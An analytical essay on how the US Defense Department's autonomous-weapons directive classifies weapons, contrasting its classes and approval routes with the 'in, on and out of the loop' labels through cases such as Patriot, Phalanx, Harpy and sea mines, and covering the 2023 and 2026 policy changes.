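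This distinction suits a ship's gun in the open sea, where almost anything flying fast and straight at the ship is an attack. It suits Patriot in 2003 much less well. The computer that mislabelled the Tornado was applying pre-programmed rules, as an automatic machine does, but the airspace over Kuwait was crowded and unpredictable, so Patriot fits only half of the description. Patriot was not one of Human Rights Watch's examples, and the organisation might well have treated it differently. The same equipment could count as automatic in one war and autonomous in the next, so the distinction is an awkward rule for what a country may build.

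Human Rights Watch's other test counts a weapon as fully autonomous if its supervision is too weak to matter. A Patriot with the kind of undertrained crew that Hawley describes would probably qualify. The test identifies the real danger, but inspectors would struggle to apply it because they would have to judge the crew as well as the weapon.

Gubrud preferred the Pentagon's approach because it gives "human on the loop" the same status as "human out of the loop", which he called "a conservative (good) policy" in a 2012 post. He did not develop the point, but there is a good argument for it. If a human supervisor were enough to take a weapon out of the autonomous class, a manufacturer could avoid the class by adding a screen and an off switch. The 2003 losses show that a supervisor may contribute little.

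The approach also has a drawback, because it gives a short-range gun that shoots at incoming missiles the same name as a machine that hunts for targets on its own over a wide area. The Directive makes up for this by exempting supervised local defence from senior review, which separates the two kinds of weapon much as Human Rights Watch does with its "automatic" category.

People outside the debate found the Pentagon's class counterintuitive from the start. *DoD issues new directive on use of autonomous drones* (2013), a news item in the journal *Industrial Robot*, wrongly reported that Patriot fell outside the Directive because it still required human supervision. In the same article David Ochmanek, a Pentagon official, said "with confidence" that no current programme would create an autonomous weapon system. He was talking about new development, but a reader could easily have concluded that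 the United States had no autonomous weapons, even though Phalanx had been at sea for more than 30 years.

### Live control in the two classes

A supervised defence can fire without approval, but its supervisor can stop it, whereas a pilot approves the launch of a fire-and-forget missile and nobody can stop it afterwards.

| Weapon | Who decides to attack this target? | Can a person stop this shot? | Can a person stop the next shot? |
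|---|---|---|---|
| Fire-and-forget missile | The pilot | Not after launch | Yes, by not firing |
| Patriot, semi-automatic mode | The operator, on the computer's advice | Yes, even in flight | Yes, by withholding approval |
| Patriot, automatic mode | The computer, unless somebody halts it | Yes, even in flight | Yes, by keeping launchers on standby |
| Phalanx, automatic mode | The computer, unless somebody halts it | Only by cutting the burst short | Yes, by switching off automatic mode |

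During an attack, people often have more control over the autonomous weapon, although no person has decided that this particular object should be the target. The classes therefore don't form a scale of human control, since the autonomous weapon would then have less of it in every column.

The ability to stop the next shot matters most when an error could repeat. Scharre argues that thousands of soldiers are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time, because people make mistakes in different ways, but that every copy of a faulty program may fail in the same way. He thinks the confusion behind the Tornado's loss could well have happened again, since Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft met constantly. A day after that loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. If nobody had been able to halt the Patriots, Scharre writes,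 they could have shot down many more aircraft.

The record supports him, with one large qualification. People did intervene after the first loss by putting the launchers on standby, but in Hawley's account that precaution led to the second loss, because an officer mistook the step that released the missiles for one that prepared them. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Patriot units launched no more missiles during the invasion. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get approval, and that the rule did no harm only because Iraq, luckily, fired no more of them.

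## Autonomous as "out of the loop": activation, modes of operation and exclusions

A Patriot battery in automatic mode is autonomous under the Directive, even though its crew can abort a missile in flight. It would stay in the same class if engineers removed every means of stopping it. The Congressional Research Service treats "human out of the loop" as another name for this class, but the phrase would describe the battery only after that change. The phrase therefore doesn't fit every weapon in the class, though it might fit the autonomous weapons that nobody supervises.

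### Weapons that the Directive does not name

The Directive has no name for unsupervised autonomous weapons, which are those not designed to let operators stop an engagement in time to prevent unacceptable damage. A weapon with neither a radio link nor an off switch belongs to this group. So does a drone that keeps attacking after it flies out of radio range, or one that dives so soon after finding a target that an operator would usually be too late to stop it. Because people can watch these two drones and sometimes stop them, Human Rights Watch would probably put them "on the loop", unless it judged the supervision too weak to count. The unnamed group is therefore somewhat wider than "out of the loop".

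After listing the permitted uses of semi-autonomous and human-supervised weapons, the policy section of the 2012 text allows "autonomous weapon systems" to apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by some forms of electronic attack. "Autonomous" here covers the whole class, so the permission extends to a jammer that chooses which radars to jam, whether or not an operator can switch it off. Because the term follows "human-supervised" in the list, readers can easily take it to mean unsupervised and overlook that the text has no separate term for unsupervised weapons.

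In 2023 the Department of Defense added the words "but is not limited to" before the mention of supervised weapons in its definition of the autonomous class. This makes clear that the class has other members, but the definition still does not name them. The Department will have regular chances to name them, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered this year's update, also requires an annual review of the Directive.

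### What people decide before activation

Human Rights Watch's definition of out-of-the-loop weapons allows no human input. Taken literally, the definition fits no weapon, since somebody has to launch or switch on every weapon.

People usually decide much more than that. According to a March note from the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Pentagon's standard of human judgment calls for people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. Someone must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. The same office's primer describes such weapons as "human out of the loop". The two descriptions are compatible only if the loop starts after activation and excludes those earlier decisions.

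For a weapon that searches for its own targets, the main decisions are where it may search, for how long, and what kind of object it may attack. A simplified calculation with illustrative figures shows how much the first two matter.

Suppose a weapon searches a set area of A square kilometres for enemy radars for T hours. Suppose also that friendly or civilian radars it would mistake for enemy ones switch on at random, on average once an hour in every 10,000 square kilometres. The chance that at least one such radar switches on during the search is 1 − exp(−AT/10,000).

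| Search area | Search time | Chance that a wrong radar switches on |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km × 10 km | 1 hour | 1% |
| 10 km × 10 km | 9 hours | 9% |
| 30 km × 30 km | 1 hour | 9% |
| 30 km × 30 km | 9 hours | 56% |

A commander can therefore keep the risk low by limiting either the area or the time, and takes a large risk by limiting neither. This is real control, which the phrase "out of the loop" doesn't reflect. But the commander controls only the risk and doesn't know which object the weapon will attack. If a friendly ship enters the area an hour after launch with its radar on, the commander may learn of it at once and still be unable to do anything.

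### The Harpy

Israel's Harpy drone is the best-known real weapon of this kind. In the sales brochure *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), the manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" that searches for, identifies and attacks enemy radars. Palladyne AI, which also markets the Harpy, advertises missions of up to nine hours and launches from canisters on land or on ships. According to Military Periscope's weapons database entry *Harpy lethal UAV*, a crew can use several at once to cover a target area.

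Sales material is weak evidence of how well a weapon works, and "fully autonomous" is not one of the Directive's terms. But the behaviour that these companies describe is specific enough to answer the four questions about any weapon:

- **Who selects the target?** The Harpy does. People decide to attack radars in an area, and the drone determines which radar it will hit.
- **How narrowly do people choose?** They choose a kind of object and a place to look for it.
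- **How long before impact?** It could be as long as nine hours.
- **Can anyone stop the attack?** Probably not. IAI describes the Harpy as "fire and forget" and lists no abort function, although it advertises one for a newer model.

Under the 2012 definitions, a Harpy used in this way is autonomous, despite the words "fire and forget" in the brochure. A crew that doesn't know which radars are in the area hasn't selected a particular target, so it can't meet the condition in the Directive's clause on fire-and-forget munitions.

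Just Security is more cautious and calls the Harpy of the early 1990s "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Some caution is justified, because a crew could also launch a Harpy at one radar in a known position and confine the search to a small area around it. The crew would then have selected an individual target, and the same drone could count as semi-autonomous. The 2012 text also left room to argue that all the radars defending one airfield were a "specific target group".

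The permission for autonomous weapons to carry out some forms of electronic attack doesn't cover the Harpy either. A Harpy strike is a form of electronic attack under the glossary's definition, which includes attacks with anti-radiation weapons (weapons that home in on radar signals). But the permission is limited to non-lethal, non-kinetic force, and the Harpy destroys radars.

The narrower version of the equation fits the Harpy well. It is an unsupervised autonomous weapon, and it is out of the loop as Scharre and Horowitz define the phrase. Most readers would probably use the phrase the same way.

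Even so, specialists disagree about whether fully autonomous weapons exist yet. CSIS states that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a machine that receives a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds the target and chooses how to strike it. It says Russia's V2U drone has come closest. Yet later in the same paper, CSIS says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Just Security reports that the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous, can reportedly select and attack targets without any operator. The Directive's test is much easier to pass than CSIS's. A weapon need only be able to select and engage targets after activation, so a drone from the 1990s can qualify.

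### When a weapon loses its link

A weapon's class depends largely on how people intend to use it, while a loop label describes what a person can do during an attack. A weapon can therefore keep its class while its label changes, most obviously when it loses contact with its operator.

The 2012 Directive requires designers of semi-autonomous weapons carried on unmanned platforms to ensure that, if communications fail or deteriorate, the weapon does not "autonomously select and engage" targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. The rule allows a drone to finish an attack without a link if an operator had already selected the target.

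| Before the link failed, the operator had | Without the link, the drone may attack | Can the operator intervene? |
|---|---|---|
| Selected one truck | That truck | No |
| Selected a particular column of trucks | Trucks in that column | No |
| Selected nothing, while the drone searched | Nothing | No |

In all three cases the operator can no longer stop the drone, so the human is out of the loop in the everyday sense, but the drone is still semi-autonomous. In the first two cases it may go on to kill people and still comply with the rule, as long as it attacks only what the operator selected. The rule doesn't specify what a drone with no selected target should do instead of attacking, such as fly home, circle until the link returns or land.

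Operators of supervised weapons must be able to stop them even when they fail, and the 2012 Department of Defense text lists jamming and degraded communications among the possible causes of failure. A sailor standing near a Phalanx gun can switch it off without a radio, but someone supervising a distant drone can't, so designers would have to make the drone stop attacking whenever the link failed. Whether that counts as giving operators "the ability to intervene" is debatable, because the drone would be stopping itself. Without such a feature, though, a remote weapon that picks its own targets could hardly meet the definition of supervised once an enemy jammed it.

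The 2023 version omits the lost-communications rule, so it no longer has a direct requirement for what a semi-autonomous drone must do when its link fails. Part of the rule's effect survives in the requirement that a weapon break off or obtain further input if it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area. A drone that starts choosing its own targets when the enemy jams it would also have an autonomous mode, which the 2023 version addresses separately.

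A missing data link doesn't settle a weapon's class, as a dispute about Libya shows. Just Security describes a 2021 UN report on the possible use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous. STM, the manufacturer, disputes this and says that a human operator carries out its precision strikes. Without a connection, nobody could have called off an attack, but the drone could have been choosing its own target or finishing an attack on one an operator had already selected. To classify the drone, an investigator would need to know what happened before the connection ended.

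### Weapons with several modes

Unlike the original Harpy, many newer loitering munitions reportedly require an operator to approve each strike, according to *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022), a report from Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The report links this requirement to uncertainty about when and where a searching weapon will attack, and to the number of civilians on the ground.

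Some munitions can operate both ways. IAI's brochure *MINI HARPY Anti-Radiation & Electro-Optic Loitering Munition* (2025) advertises both "automatic search and engagement" and a "Man in the Loop" feature to avoid collateral damage. The munition can also abort an attack and try again. Janes, a defence news and data company, quotes an IAI statement that operators keep control "up to the last moment" and can stop an attack at any stage.

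The brochure gives the Mini Harpy a range of 100 kilometres, a speed of 200 knots (about 370 kilometres an hour) and an endurance of one hour. At that speed it would reach its maximum range in about 16 minutes and have up to 44 minutes left to search. Suppose a crew launched one under orders that a human approve each strike, let it attack by itself under supervision when several radars appeared, and then lost contact when it flew behind a hill. The human would have been in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop within an hour. This flight is imagined, and IAI does not explain how the automatic and man-in-the-loop features fit together, but the labels would change in the same way for any weapon with both options.

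A weapon's class under the Directive doesn't change from minute to minute. The 2012 text has no rule about weapons with several modes, so a lawyer could reasonably have called Patriot semi-autonomous in one mode and autonomous in the other. The 2023 version counts weapons "with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes of operation" as autonomous, mainly to settle which weapons need senior approval. A Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode is therefore part of an autonomous system even while an operator approves every launch. The operator is "in the loop" at that moment, but if the Directive's classes matched the loop labels, the battery would have to be "on the loop" or "out of the loop".

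The 2023 rule depends on intention as well as technical ability. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if it has no mode in which its users *intend* it to function autonomously. The classification of Anduril's Altius drones could therefore depend on how their users intend to operate them. According to Just Security, the drones' software can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks by groups of drones. Anduril has marketed them as having an "operator on the loop", but their operators reportedly approve every strike.

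The Altius could count as semi-autonomous if the US military bought it only for attacks that an operator approves, but the same drone would be autonomous under the 2023 text if the military also planned to let it attack under supervision. The evidence about the Altius is thin. It includes only a marketing phrase and a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive that Just Security reports second-hand, and neither shows which mode crews use today. A company has an interest in stressing autonomy to military buyers and human approval to everyone else, so its wording can't settle the weapon's class.

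### What the Directive leaves out

Several kinds of weapon fall outside the Directive altogether, even though the loop labels can describe some of them easily.

| Excluded in 2012 | What people control | Nearest loop label |
|---|---|---|
| Wire- or laser-guided munitions that an operator steers | The attack all the way to impact | In the loop |
| Unguided munitions, such as ordinary shells | Where to aim and when to fire | In the loop when firing, out of the loop afterwards |
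| Mines | Where to lay them and what sets them off | Out of the loop |
| Unexploded munitions | Nothing, once they have failed to go off | Out of the loop |
| Autonomous and semi-autonomous cyber systems | Depends on the program | Any of the three |
| Unarmed, unmanned platforms | Depends on the vehicle | Any of the three for movement, none for attacks |

The Directive excludes both weapons that people control until impact and mines, which can kill years after they are laid, so a weapon's absence from the autonomous class is not evidence that a person controls it. The Directive doesn't give its reasons for the exclusions. Mines were probably left out because separate laws and policies already covered them, while a missile that a soldier steers by hand raises few questions about machine judgment.

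The mine that Scharre and Horowitz compared with a toaster has a very simple mechanical trigger, but others are more sophisticated. Suppose a navy lays one of these on the seabed in a strait, to attack submarines that pass during the following three months. An attack would go like this:

1. Before laying the mine, the crew sets the date on which it will become active and loads recordings of the sounds that enemy submarines make.
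2. The ship leaves, and nobody can communicate with the mine.
3. Seven weeks later, the mine's sensors pick up a vessel.
4. The software compares the sound with the recordings and finds a close enough match.
5. The mine releases a small torpedo, which homes in on the vessel.

This mine meets the definition of an autonomous weapon system because it selects and engages a target without further intervention. People chose the place, the dates and the kind of target, as they do for a Harpy, but they did so seven weeks before the attack rather than a few hours. By the time of the attack, the vessel might belong to a neutral country, or the war might be over. Yet the Directive doesn't apply to mines, so this one doesn't have to meet its requirements for testing, training and human judgment.

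The exclusion would be hard to apply in borderline cases. Neither version defines "mine", and the 2012 version covers guided munitions that can select their own targets, which sounds very much like the torpedo. If the navy put the same sensors, software and torpedo aboard an unmanned submarine and programmed it to wait in the strait, the Directive would cover the submarine as an autonomous weapon system, because its definition of an unmanned platform includes underwater vehicles, but the mine would still be excluded. "Out of the loop" fits both, so it is more helpful to a ship's captain who wants to know whether anyone can call off the attack.

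The 2023 exclusions are almost the same, except for a new one covering systems that are not weapon systems. CSIS thinks this kind of boundary misses where decisions are now made, since software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs drones can select and engage targets in the Directive's sense. It wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover any "agent" that can do this, including software that commands munitions. This proposal is useful because it covers the decision to attack wherever it is made. But CSIS also says the Directive would cover any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill". That could include a program that only schedules reconnaissance flights, so the Pentagon would need a narrower test.

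### A name for weapons that nobody can stop

"Out of the loop" is a poor translation of "autonomous", but a short label for weapons that nobody can stop would still be useful. Another Just Security article defends the loop labels on the ground that the machine gains freedom of action and people lose direct control as a weapon moves from in the loop to on the loop to out of the loop. Civilians near a target, neutral shipping companies and commanders of nearby friendly forces all have good reason to care whether someone can cancel an attack, which the Directive's classes don't indicate.

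Horowitz objects that loop language implies continuous oversight. That is a good reason not to make "in the loop" a legal requirement, but a weaker reason to reject a label that only informs people, because someone who hears that a shell or a homing missile can't be called back has learned something true about it.

Two separate terms are needed. The first is for the unnamed part of the Directive's class. "Unsupervised autonomous weapon" would be enough, as long as the glossary stated that it covers weapons whose operators can intervene only when it is too late. The second is for attacks that nobody can stop, whoever chose the target. A phrase such as "no abort after launch" would describe these better than "out of the loop", because it specifies what people can't do and from what point. It could apply to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

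To be reliable, "out of the loop" would need to distinguish a weapon built without an abort function from one whose link has been jammed, because a commander can plan for the lack of an abort function but may not foresee the jamming. It would also need to include a length of time, because it applies equally well to a HARM missile that flies for minutes, a Harpy that may search for hours, and the mine in the strait, which would be dangerous for months.

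## What the equation hid about which weapons need approval

A HARM missile, a Harpy drone and a seabed mine all fit the description "out of the loop", but the Pentagon would handle their approval differently. HARM crews fire at a radar they have picked out, so the missile counts as semi-autonomous and goes through the ordinary procurement process. If the US Navy wanted Harpies to search for radars, three of the Pentagon's most senior officials would have to agree before development and again before any unit received them. The Directive doesn't apply to the mine.

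The Department wrote its classes mainly to sort weapons by approval route. But the route also depends on what a weapon will attack, what kind of force it will use and what it will defend, none of which the loop labels cover.

### The rules of 2012

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive lists three combinations of weapon class and use that go through the ordinary approval process. Almost all others need senior review.

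| Class | Intended use | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Lethal or non-lethal force, with no limit on the kind of target | Ordinary |
| Human-supervised autonomous | Local defence of crewed bases, ships and vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks, without selecting people as targets | Ordinary |
| Autonomous, supervised or not | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jamming | Ordinary |
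| Autonomous, supervised or not | Anything else | Senior review |

Weapons on the ordinary route still face a good deal of checking. The services must test the hardware and software of every weapon that the Directive covers, train its operators and review its legality. Senior review comes on top. Before formal development, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must satisfy themselves on five points:

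1. The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment.
2. The weapon finishes an engagement in the time its users intend, or else stops or asks for input.
3. The design guards against failure and tampering.
4. Plans for realistic tests exist.
5. Lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

Before fielding, the same three officials check six more points, including crew training, the clarity of the controls and a full legal review. If the need is urgent, the Deputy Secretary can waive everything except the legal review.

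Because the approval route depends on a weapon's intended use, a weapon can need review without any change to its hardware. Commanders may not use or modify a weapon outside the exempt uses unless the senior officials approve. Without that approval, for example, a unit could not take an automatic gun from a base's defences and set it to find and attack trucks on its own.

### One label, two routes

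If a gun fires in automatic mode while a sailor watches and can switch it off, the sailor is on the loop, whether the gun protects a crewed ship, protects an uncrewed one or picks out people on a beach. The approval rules treat these uses differently, and the 2023 reissue moved one of them to another approval route.

| Weapon and use | Loop label | Route in 2012 | Route in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
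| Tank gun that fires only at vehicles its gunner approves | In | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Homing missile fired at a chosen ship, with no means of recall | In, for those who accept the equation | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Automatic gun defending a crewed ship against missiles | On | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| The same gun defending an uncrewed ship | On | Senior review | Ordinary |
| The same gun set to pick out people | On | Senior review | Senior review |
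| Drone that hunts tanks while an operator watches | On | Senior review | Senior review |
| Jammer that chooses radars and that nobody can switch off | Out | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Drone that hunts radars and that nobody can recall | Out | Senior review | Senior review |
| Drone built to hunt tanks alone, on a mission where an operator approves each strike | In | Unclear | Senior review |

In the last column, every label appears beside both routes, so someone who knows only that a weapon has a human "on the loop" can't tell whether senior officials had to approve it.

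The homing missile matters most in practice, since every major military uses such weapons. Readers told that semi-autonomous missiles have a "human in the loop" would hardly guess that the class includes missiles that nobody can call back after launch, or that these need no senior review. The exemption is reasonable for a short-range missile whose gunner can see the target, but harder to defend for one that flies for an hour or more and then picks out its target ship from several. It also gives programme managers a reason to want the semi-autonomous label, which spares them two rounds of approval. When the Pentagon classed the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile as semi-autonomous, it also put the missile on the ordinary approval route.

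### The changes of 2023

The 2012 exemption for supervised defence covered weapons that defended staffed bases or the crewed vehicles carrying them. Scharre (2023), in *Noteworthy*, a line-by-line commentary, explains that this kept people near enough to shut the weapon down by hand if it malfunctioned. In 2023 the Department of Defense dropped this requirement and allowed "networked defense", in which the weapon can be away from the base or vehicle it defends. A supervisor far from the launcher depends on a data link that an enemy can jam, but both arrangements are called "on the loop".

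The reissue also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Scharre notes that the exemption for defending crewed ships and bases applies only to time-critical or saturation attacks, whereas the one for uncrewed vehicles has no such limit. Read literally, the text may give a robot boat wider permission to open fire without senior review than the automatic gun on a destroyer, which the drafters may not have intended.

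Both versions bar the exempt defensive weapons from selecting people as targets. The 2023 version limits them to "materiel targets", meaning equipment, and Scharre's examples of what the exemption covers include aircraft and vehicles. A crewed aircraft is materiel, so the limit would not have protected the two men in the Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003.

One change made the rules stricter by requiring senior review for a weapon with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode, unless an exemption applies. A supervised Patriot that defends a base against missiles is exempt even though it has several modes, so it stays on the ordinary approval route. Scharre uses Aegis and Patriot as examples of the rule, so his comment could suggest that both need the review. The rule mainly affects attack weapons, such as a drone that can hunt alone but normally waits for approval.

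The review grew from 11 checks to 14. One new check is whether the weapon's design and the way crews will use it account for risks to things that are not targets. Officials must also review an approved weapon again if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially. The waiver clause no longer excludes the legal review, but another paragraph requires the services to review the legality of any such weapon they buy, so some legal check should remain even with a waiver.

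Scharre points out that under the old text, nothing in the procurement process required a programme to check whether its weapon needed senior review. The Department now has to make programmes document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. Outsiders could see how the Pentagon reasoned about a case like the anti-ship missile if they could read such a record.

### No class is off limits

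Neither version bans any of the three classes. Michael Horowitz, then the official in charge of the policy, told reporters in January 2023 that the Directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense). A later Breaking Defense article (2023) reported that he said it does not cover science and technology work, the laboratory stage before formal development. Researchers can therefore build and try out a machine that picks its own targets before any senior official has to approve it.

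On what Just Security calls a natural reading of the policy, the US military does not currently authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapon. That is right to the extent that no exemption covers one. But the three officials could approve such a weapon at any time, and outsiders might not find out. In 2022 Gregory Allen wrote in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that no part of the Department had tried to get a weapon through senior review, which he took as proof of how demanding the review was. Programme managers may also have found it easier to describe their weapons as semi-autonomous, or have believed that the policy forbade any other kind.

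The Pentagon has disclosed little since then. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, and its *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still found the Department "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the policy.

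Congress requires the Pentagon to give some of this information to congressional committees. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Secretary must report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A later law, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, requires notice of any waiver within 30 days, including the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The notice may have a classified annex. These requirements partly meet the call in Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) for transparent reviews and few waivers.

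All the classes must meet one standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is also the first item that senior reviewers check. The appropriate level can differ even between functions of one weapon, according to a 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service. A missile crew can meet the standard by choosing which ship to attack, and a Patriot crew by deciding when to switch on the automatic mode. A rule that required a human "in the loop", commanding each shot, would forbid that mode.

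### The belief that policy requires a person in the loop

People soon began to read such a rule into the policy. The essay *US killer robot policy* (September 2013) complained that many saw the Directive as cautious. One account said it promised that a human would always decide when a robot kills a person. Others thought it imposed a ten-year moratorium, probably because the text was due to expire in November 2022 unless the Department renewed it. Even the campaigners who studied the policy in April 2013 said it had a basic requirement that a human be in the loop.

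In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who ran the requirements division of the Pentagon's counter-drone office, made the same mistake. He said that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop" and that policy required a human somewhere in the decision cycle to authorise the engagement. Allen quotes this and writes that Pelini is "simply wrong".

Pelini's error concerned his own field. Drones are equipment, and shooting them down as they swarm towards a base is the kind of local defence that the 2012 text allows a supervised weapon to carry out without approval for each shot or senior review. An officer who believes otherwise may never ask for such a weapon, or may insist on one that needs a person to approve every shot and so fails against a swarm. He spoke of authorising the engagement, which nobody does in automatic mode, though a more generous reading is possible because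 the commander who switches that mode on does take part in the decision "at some point", in Pelini's phrase.

Allen's other example is weaker. General Mike Murray, who headed Army Futures Command, said in April 2021 that a lethal effect against another human needs a human in the decision-making process. Murray presented this as where he personally drew the line and called it "well within our current policies", which may mean only that the policies allow his line. The reporter's outlet, Breaking Defense, described it as official policy, and Allen was right to correct that. He goes slightly too far in writing that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy, because the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review uses it for decisions about nuclear weapons.

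The error persisted after the correction. In June 2026 a Defense Department official said in a statement to NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the Directive upholds the principle that a human operator "has always been in the loop" whenever the military uses autonomous functions. No version of the Directive contains this principle. The official also said that the operator and the chain of command are responsible, so the official may have meant that a person always answers for the attack, which is a fair account of the policy. But the statement is wrong as a description of how weapons work, because a Phalanx in automatic mode can fire without an operator approving the target.

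Contrary to what some journalists have reported, US policy "does not prohibit the development or employment" of lethal autonomous weapon systems, according to a Congressional Research Service primer. The primer later pairs the Pentagon's classes with the loop labels.

Its readers therefore have both the equation and the correction, and the two are compatible. If the policy regulates a class called "out of the loop", it evidently contemplates weapons of that class. So the equation doesn't by itself lead to the belief that the United States requires a person in the loop, and neither Pelini nor the official in 2026 cited the equation. A more likely source is the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". People who already think of human control as a scale from "in" to "out" will tend to read that phrase as "in the loop". The equation probably encouraged that way of thinking, though nobody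 has shown how much.

### The case for the equation

There is a respectable case for equating the Directive's classes with the loop labels. The Directive's definitions are long, and one depends on what is inside a missile seeker's acquisition basket, whereas "in, on and out of the loop" takes seconds to explain. Just Security argues that democratic oversight needs a vocabulary that commentators, companies and the armed services committees can share, and the loop labels come closest to providing one.

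The loop labels also concern the right subject, because both they and the Directive's classes are based on the operator's role rather than on how advanced the machine is. A journalist who replaces "semi-autonomous" with "human in the loop" at least prompts readers to ask what the person does, which is more useful than asking whether the weapon contains artificial intelligence.

The labels are a poor guide to approval. A reader who assumes that weapons with a human in the loop take the ordinary route and all others need senior review gets five of the table's nine cases right under the 2023 rules. Putting "on the loop" weapons on the ordinary route as well also gets five right. The table deliberately includes awkward cases, and most weapons that the US military buys are probably semi-autonomous, so the rule would do better across the whole inventory. But it fails on attack drones, robot boats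 and weapons with several modes, which are the ones Congress is now arguing about.

The accurate version is simple enough for the public to understand, so simplicity doesn't justify these errors. Senior officials must approve a weapon that chooses its own targets, unless people supervise it while it defends against equipment or it uses only non-lethal means such as jamming. That sentence leaves out details, but an officer in Pelini's position who had learned it would have known that he could buy an automatic gun for shooting down drones. The loop labels remain useful for describing a person's part in a particular attack, but using them as names for the policy's classes misled people, including some who worked under the policy.

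### "Fully autonomous" in the Anthropic dispute

The choice of words became part of a contract dispute in early 2026. The Pentagon had adopted a policy that companies must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in February and March after the company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

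"Fully autonomous" is not one of the Directive's terms. If it means the Directive's whole autonomous class, it includes a supervised gun that shoots down missiles. The Congressional Research Service contrasts "full autonomy" with supervised weapons, so it would leave such a gun out, as would Human Rights Watch. A safeguard on "fully autonomous" weapons would cover quite different weapons depending on whose definition the two sides had in mind.

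Under either definition, it would not cover software that proposes targets for a person to approve. NOTUS relays a report that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, or one every 86 seconds on average. If people approved those targets, the missiles that hit them could all have been semi-autonomous.

A promise to keep to lawful uses would not clearly include senior review, because that requirement comes from a directive the Department wrote and can rewrite.

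### The update due in September 2026

The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the Directive. The memorandum does not mention the loop, the three classes or the senior review, but it calls for AI that is "controllable", meaning that people can monitor what a system does and take corrective action as needed. That comes close to "on the loop", and a homing missile in flight would not meet it. However, the memorandum applies the term to AI technologies in general and does not specify how it applies to weapons.

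It also tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Senator Gallego quoted that phrase in a letter a week later and asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire, including from software's targeting recommendations. He wrote that the existing policy ensures that weapons "allow for termination". The 2023 text requires a weapon to stop or seek input if it can't finish an attack within the intended time and area, but the supervised subclass is the only one for which it requires that operators be able to stop an engagement. Gallego, who was defending the policy, therefore credited it with more human control than it requires.

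Congress may put parts of the policy into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June. As Arms Control Today describes it, the draft would write the existing review process into statute, keep the standard of appropriate human judgment and forbid the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also require that systems:

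- allow operators to supervise them,
- include a way to intervene or terminate,
- have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control,
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

These requirements would come closer than anything in the Directive to a rule that somebody must be on the loop. If they covered semi-autonomous munitions, ordinary fire-and-forget missiles would immediately violate them. The committee presumably does not want that, since it also urges the Department to "maximize uses" of the technology. If they covered only autonomous weapons, they would prohibit drones that nobody can recall but still allow missiles with the same limitation. The bill would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking performance, but this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

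Horowitz told NOTUS in June that he was not very worried about the update itself, because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. He also said Congress could usefully pass a law placing humans at the centre of decisions to use force. At the time, the bill had not reached the Senate floor.

In July, CSIS proposed a different remedy, arguing that the revision will matter only if the definition of an autonomous weapon system covers the software that directs munitions. Under that definition, a program that assigned targets to a hundred semi-autonomous missiles without a person's approval would count as an autonomous weapon and need senior review, whereas a review of one missile at a time could pass all hundred. CSIS also wants American forces to start experimenting with autonomy now, in training and exercises. Its proposal would add scrutiny to the systems it hopes to speed up,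 a tension the paper doesn't address.

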